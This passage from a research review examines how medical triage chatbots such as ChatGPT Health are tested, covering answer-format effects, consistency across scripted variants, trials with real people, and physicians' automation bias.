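After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook cases: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 variants. The researchers ran these tests on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

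Counting all six emergencies would lower the failure rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails real patients, because both depend on how many of the chosen scenarios involved asthma. A reviewer also objected that the model had not been tested 960 times if the variations hardly affected its answers. This is the problem of correlated variants described earlier, and it reduces the emergency sample to two illnesses.

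Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger is that an illness will get worse. The asthma replies fit this conclusion, since several cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. But this is a broad conclusion to draw from one illness that the chatbot nearly always misjudged and another that it misjudged occasionally.

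### What disagreement would have found

A tester with the same answers but no physicians could still calculate the minimum error rate derived earlier, 1 minus the share of the most common answer, for each set of 16. All 33 wrong answers were C, so each set contained at most two different answers.

| Case | Answered C | Answered D | Minimum error from disagreement | Error according to the physicians |
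|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 | 3 | 3/16 (19%) | 13/16 (81%) |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 | 1 | 1/16 (6%) | 15/16 (94%) |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 | 11 | 5/16 (31%) | 5/16 (31%) |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 | 16 | 0/16 (0%) | 0/16 (0%) |
| All four | 33 | 31 | 9/64 (14%) | 33/64 (52%) |

Disagreement guarantees 9 errors out of 33. It gives the exact error rate for ketoacidosis, where most answers were right, but a rate far below the actual one for asthma, where most were wrong. Ranking the four cases by disagreement would put ketoacidosis with test results first and make asthma with symptoms only, the case with the most errors, look almost as safe as stroke.

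A majority vote would have increased the number of wrong answers about asthma from 28 to 32. Two reference answers from a doctor, one for each illness, would have been enough to mark all 64 answers.

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and accuracy when they compared answers to the same case.

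### Failures that show without the physicians' answers

Some failures violate a relation that should hold between two versions of a case. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for all 16 ketoacidosis patients. When the message also included blood results that met the diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health recommended that five of the 16 see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Evidence that confirms an emergency should not make the advice less urgent, so at least one answer in each of those five pairs is wrong.

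The tester can see this without a reference answer, but needs enough medical knowledge to interpret the blood results. The same blood tests showed normal potassium and kidney function, which some replies described as reassuring. Each variant was also asked only once, so the five less urgent answers may reflect run-to-run variation rather than the effect of the blood results, though they would still be mistakes.

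Averaging over illnesses would have hidden the pattern. For asthma, including the test results reduced failures from 15 to 13. For the two emergencies together, failures rose from 47% without results to 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The clearest violation concerned ChatGPT's "Help is available" banner, which links to a crisis line. One scenario described a patient with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Normal laboratory results do not make a suicidal patient safer, so this difference violates an invariance relation. A tester can detect it by checking for the banner, without interpreting any prose.

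The researchers then tested seven suicide scenarios, each with and without laboratory results, again using 16 variants of each version. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 sets. In one scenario the earlier pattern was reversed: the banner appeared in all 16 variants with results and in seven of the 16 without, so laboratory results do not simply switch it off. A tester looking for disagreement within a set would have found nothing wrong with the ten sets where the banner never appeared.

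Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for inversion is weaker than the evidence for inconsistency. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, and in 23 of 96 replies to those with active thoughts but no method. In each group, it appeared in only one scenario.

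### When family or friends play down the symptoms

Of the four changes, only the minimising statement had a statistically significant effect, and only in borderline cases. With the statement, 32 of 240 answers (13.3%) differed from the answer to the plain version of the case, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it.

The published odds ratio is 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6, but the share of changed answers rose fourfold, and the odds calculated directly from the counts rose by a factor of 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows for the advice changing more easily in some cases than in others.

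These changes are hard to count as errors, because the physicians accepted two levels of urgency in a borderline case, and only 3 of the 480 answers were less urgent than the physicians allowed. The statement still influenced the answers, and it probably should not have, since a relative's opinion is weak evidence about an illness.

The advice also did not clearly become less urgent. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Eight of the 40 changes occurred without the statement. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough slightly less often with the statement (13%) than without it (18%), but this difference may be due to chance.

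Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the experiment could have missed a large one. For Black patients, the odds ratio for insufficiently urgent advice was 1.96, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53. Four of the five ketoacidosis failures, identified from the published explanations, involved Black patients. If the five failures were distributed at random among the 16 variants, the chance that at least four involved Black patients would be about one in seven.

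### The objection to the forced letter

In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney replied that the format of the test, not the ability of the models, caused the failures. People do not normally tell a chatbot to answer with a letter and not to ask questions. In October, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) softened that claim because of a second experiment, in a revised version of the paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

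Their original experiment gave each of five models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times when it could answer freely. The corresponding counts were 6 and 25 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0 and 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

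The illness was the same in both formats, so the right advice was too. For three of the five models, changing the answer format therefore produced larger violations than the changes to wording and identity usually do.

The researchers also compared the exam-like format with ordinary patient messages across 17 scenarios. The ordinary messages raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, to 70.1%. This comparison has several weaknesses:

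- ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so the researchers tested other models.
- Language models had written the scenarios under a physician's direction, and the ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill than the one in the original study.
- The two conditions differed in the background instructions as well as the answer format.
- LLM judges converted the free-text replies into letters.

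On the original symptom-only messages, even with the forced-letter answer format, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variants of both the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The same format made it fail on the new asthma case, so the description of the case must matter as well as the format.

In the same check, the minimising statement had a stronger effect than Ramaswamy and colleagues had found. Claude Opus 4.6 advised the ketoacidosis patient to go to the emergency department in all eight variants without the statement, but in only one of the eight with it. If the same level of urgency is right for all 16 variants, at least seven of the answers are wrong.

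### The same cases in four formats

In the second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the plain version of each of the 60 original cases. They used either the original message or a version rewritten in a patient's own words, and asked the models either to answer with a letter or to reply freely. A physician compared the rewritten messages with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency.

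| Message | Reply | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies rated below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time the most natural format had the lowest accuracy, and the researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores triage accuracy. The right-hand column covers only four cases, two versions each of asthma and ketoacidosis. Even so, the same six models could appear to fail in a sixth of emergencies or in half, depending on how the tester asked.

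The judges gave a C to all the free-text replies that make up the 50%. Many of these replies gave conditional advice. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges' instructions were to mark the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often read this as C. When the same message required the models to answer with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

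That conditional advice amounts to D for a patient who has no way of testing, but it depends on the reading for a patient with a meter, so a single letter cannot represent both cases. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free replies made more urgent care conditional on information the model had not been given, and 37% included a question for the patient.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a failure rate that varies this much with the format is a property of the measurement. But they concede that each format produced a new reply. Their experiment therefore cannot distinguish changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

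### Softer advice in prose

A larger comparison suggests that the advice itself often changes. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 527 clear cases from five collections, including the Mount Sinai one. They asked for a letter answer in one format and a conversational reply in the other, and used an LLM judge to interpret the replies. When the formats disagreed, the conversational reply was less urgent 91% of the time.

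Every model was less likely to exaggerate the urgency and more likely to understate it when replying in conversational prose than when choosing a letter. Claude Opus 4.7 went from understating it in 7% of cases to 26%, and GPT-5-mini from 17% to 29%. GPT-5-mini is of particular interest because ChatGPT Health was running on a version of it in January, according to the Mount Sinai team's log.

Linzmayer and colleagues describe a common pattern in emergencies, where the reply opens with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor, and only later lists the reasons to go to hospital. A judge may score such a reply too harshly, but a frightened patient may also stop reading early. The judge agreed with human markers about as often as the markers agreed with each other, which was 73% of the time.

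The effect on overall accuracy varied by model. Five of the 12 did significantly better in conversation and three with letters. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, also found mixed effects among small open models on the 60 cases. Free text raised accuracy by 17 points for Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10 for the larger Gemma 3 12B.

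The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. They could tell whether a case was an emergency from the activity while a model was processing the patient's story, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in both formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the model produced its answer letter. This suggests that the models represented the case similarly in both formats and that the difference arose during answer selection. However, this is a correlation in three small models and may not hold for the much larger ones that the public uses.

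### Whether the asthma answer is right

Much of the headline figure also depends on whether D was the right answer for the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues justify D by citing the patient's raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and reduced peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out), which together indicate that breathing may soon fail. The symptom-only version has the same reference answer but includes none of these measurements, and it produced the most failures, 15 out of 16.

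The physician who audited replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient needed a D, but this is one opinion, and the physician is a co-author of the critique. The six models in the second experiment mostly chose C for the symptom-only version in every format, but their agreement could be a shared error. Linzmayer and colleagues had 20 emergency physicians available to label cases, but reused the Mount Sinai answers without asking the physicians to check them.

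If C were the only right answer for asthma, the wrong answers would be the four Ds and the five ketoacidosis failures, or 9 of 64, the same number that disagreement guaranteed. If C and D were both acceptable, only the five ketoacidosis failures would be wrong. A tester who wants to know if the error rate is 14% or 52% has to determine which answers are medically acceptable for asthma.

### Making the format part of the test

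A reviewer suggested open-ended replies before the Mount Sinai study appeared. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that lettered answers make the scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that free replies might contain more hedged advice. They had tried only one message template, with and without test results. They also argued that their error rates were probably a minimum, because real patients write less complete messages. The later experiments do not support such a general claim, since changing the message and the format sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

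OpenAI raised an objection similar to the Macquarie researchers'. A spokesperson told Pulse, a British news site for doctors, that the company welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that OpenAI continuously updates the model. The objection about typical use is fair, but typical use would not necessarily look safer, given how often models soften their advice in conversation. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI introduced a new Health in ChatGPT feature in July 2026, so the January results may not describe the current product.

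Testers can address the dispute over answer format by making format a fifth factor. Asking for both a letter and a free reply would have doubled the 960 answers to 1,920 without requiring any new reference answers. A program can mark the letters, but the free replies would take more work because a person has to decide which letter a reply such as "be seen today, or go now if your ketones are high" matches, preferably before seeing which model wrote it.

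Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it answers that the tester has written in advance. In the ketoacidosis case, a chatbot that asked for the patient's readings would receive a glucose level of 320 mg/dL and a ketone level seven times the normal limit. If it still advised waiting a day or two, the answer format could no longer explain the error.

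## Studies with patients and clinicians

The writer of a test case about ketoacidosis knows that the patient has diabetes, but a real patient might mention only that they keep being sick. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how well chatbots work with ordinary people, involving 1,298 adults in the UK. The participants, who were not ill themselves, each read a description of a medical problem and decided what to do about it.

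### The same scenarios with and without people

Three doctors revised ten everyday scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses between August and October 2024, and ten reference answers were enough to mark all 2,400.

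When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

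| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Performance therefore fell in two steps. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often when their information came from participants, and participants then named one about half as often as the models had. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the share was not much higher among the conditions participants named.

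A rough calculation shows how much the second step matters. If the models had mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, and people had still taken up half of these suggestions, about half the participants would have named one. Judging by its odds, nearly half the control group named one without a chatbot.

### What the transcripts showed

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model's replies were likely to cover.

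The researchers also found the kind of contradiction that scripted variants are designed to expose. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists sensitivity to slight differences in questions as one of three main problems. The example shows the problem can be dangerous, but Bean and colleagues call it an extreme case and do not estimate how often it happens. Each person sent their message once, so random variation between runs could also explain the difference. The evidence that people leave out facts and overlook good suggestions is stronger.

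All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but medical exam scores would not show whether they do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

Simulated patients were not a good substitute for people either. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

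### When the message lacks the decisive fact

Scripted variants usually contain all the facts needed for an answer, because otherwise the reference answer would not apply to them. A model can therefore pass every such test without asking about anything the patient has not mentioned. Doctors do much of their diagnostic work by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

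In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that opened with a vague message. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". All three models gave advice on home care, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. Comparing the three replies would not have revealed the problem, because all three left out the same question.

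In 9 of the 12 conversations, which covered four cases and three models, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the other three, the patient wrote "chest hurt", and all three models listed emergency warning signs and asked questions. Instructing the models to ask the most important questions first eliminated the early home-care advice, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The demonstration was small, with one run per case, model and condition, but it used much newer models than Bean and colleagues did.

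*PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, found a similar limitation in GPT-6 Sol. When a simulated patient with vision changes asked to focus on what to do next, the model gave a plan but never collected several relevant details. When another patient supplied those details, the model used them to refine its recommendation.

A tester can test for such failures by listing the facts that would change the reference answer and removing them one at a time. Each shortened message needs a new expected answer, usually a request for the missing fact or advice that depends on it. With four such facts, this method adds only four variants, whereas using every combination of present and missing facts would make 16.

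### Few studies of real conversations

Few studies have measured whether chatbots give consistent advice in real patients' conversations. Hua and colleagues note that even studies using patients' own messages are less common than those using exam questions or cases written by clinicians.

Many real health questions are available. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 health conversations with chatbots, containing 25,000 user messages, to study how people ask for information. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) pairs patients' questions and follow-ups with physicians' replies and measures accuracy as the conversation continues. Neither mainly tests whether two patients with the same problem get the same advice.

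The studies that measure consistency are small or do not involve conversations. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, researchers asked ChatGPT 16 questions from patients twice, four days apart, and the answers to 14 of them received the same accuracy rating both times. With so few questions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran each medication review ten times on real patients' records. The scores were highly consistent (a standard deviation below 0.1) for only 27 of 190 patients. The LLM judge's scoring varied about a fifth as much, so most of the variation came from the reviews.

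Users also write variants of their own questions. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 participants worried about leaving out something important, and one described ending up in "a loop of rephrasing". Someone who rephrases a question until the answer sounds right might settle on a wrong answer.

The trial by Bean and colleagues could help fill this gap because they published its 1,800 conversations with chatbots, an average of 180 for each scenario. A tester could give the participants' opening messages to a current model and compare its advice with the doctors' answers for the ten scenarios. The wording would come from people instead of a program, but a clinician would first have to separate the complete messages from those that lack a decisive fact.

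### Doctors are inconsistent too

Doctors also disagree, and irrelevant details can sway them, as *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* notes. So it may be unfair to expect perfect consistency from a chatbot. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on the same altered cases in *The MedPerturb Dataset*.

The researchers made 800 clinical texts from 200 source cases, using the same four changes to gender and tone as in *The Medium is the Message*. They also used GPT-4 to turn some cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then to summarise the patient's replies. For each text, four models and three human readers answered the same questions as before about home care, clinician visits and tests. The readers were 36 medical students, so their answers may not represent those of experienced doctors.

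Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes to gender and tone affected the models more than the students, while changes of format affected the students more. The first conclusion rests on mutual information, a measure of how much an answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the altered one:

I = Σ P(a, b) ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where a is the answer before the change, b is the answer after it, and the sum covers every combination of yes and no. The researchers took a higher value to mean a more stable reader, but the measure is also low when a reader gives nearly everybody the same answer. Suppose a model recommends managing at home for 2% of patients and never changes its advice. Its mutual information is 0.10. A student who recommends it for half the patients, and changes a fifth of those decisions in each direction, scores 0.19. The student looks about twice as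 stable as a model that never changed its mind.

This matters because most of the models almost never recommended managing at home. Other figures suggest that the students did respond to tone. For the cancer patients' messages, the students' majority answer about managing at home matched the models' in 38% of the original cases and 94% of the dramatic versions. The models' answers could change very little, so the students must have become much less willing to recommend it.

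The evidence on format is more convincing. When the students read summaries, they made over 30% more recommendations to manage at home and 20% fewer for tests and other resources, while the models' averages barely changed. Different students read the original and the summary of each case, but random differences between them would not explain such a consistent shift.

The students may have been right to change their advice. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so the summary would omit any fact the doctor didn't ask about. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that lost information could explain the result. If so, the original answers should not have been reused for the summaries, and the models' consistency may have been a fault.

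### What doctors' disagreement implies for a chatbot

Models can be much more consistent than a group of doctors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable choices. On 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same answer. The models answered each dilemma ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times on 82% of the dilemmas. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) also found less variation among models' ratings than among physicians', with median standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.55 for models and 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians.

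These comparisons mix two kinds of variation, because twenty-five physicians differ in their training and priorities, while ten replies from one model differ mainly by chance. A fairer comparison for run-to-run variation would be to ask one doctor about the same case again after the doctor had forgotten it, but Chandak and colleagues asked each physician about each dilemma only once.

A model that always makes the same choice is not making a mistake when both choices are reasonable. But Chandak and colleagues warn that a widely used model would apply its own priorities to many patients. Answering at random in the same proportions as the physicians would hardly be better. A chatbot could instead explain both choices and ask what matters to the patient.

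When a case has one right answer, a chatbot's consistency is no advantage if it repeats the same errors. Disagreement among doctors at least means that a second opinion can help. Suppose each doctor misjudges a fifth of cases, independently of other doctors, while a chatbot always misjudges the same fifth. A patient who asks two doctors gets two wrong answers 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), while a patient who asks the chatbot twice gets two wrong answers 20% of the time. Real doctors share some errors, so their figure would be higher than 4%.

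A chatbot should therefore have to match doctors on accuracy, including how often it misses emergencies. It is not enough for it to contradict itself less often than doctors contradict one another. The right comparison also depends on what the patient would do otherwise. Many people at home would search the web, and the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested offered no improvement over that.

### What an undetected error costs

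Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors catch a chatbot's mistakes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

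Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the flawed group's cases contained an error, so if scores on the other cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how wrong advice compares with no advice.

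Access to a model can still help on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

Apparent evidence made physicians more likely to accept the model's errors. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, those who thought a cited source supported the model gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 cases for those who saw no such support.

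A record of correct answers may have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

Doctors might check some of these errors more carefully if they were warned that the model's answers disagree, but neither Qazi and colleagues nor Chanda and colleagues tested such a warning.
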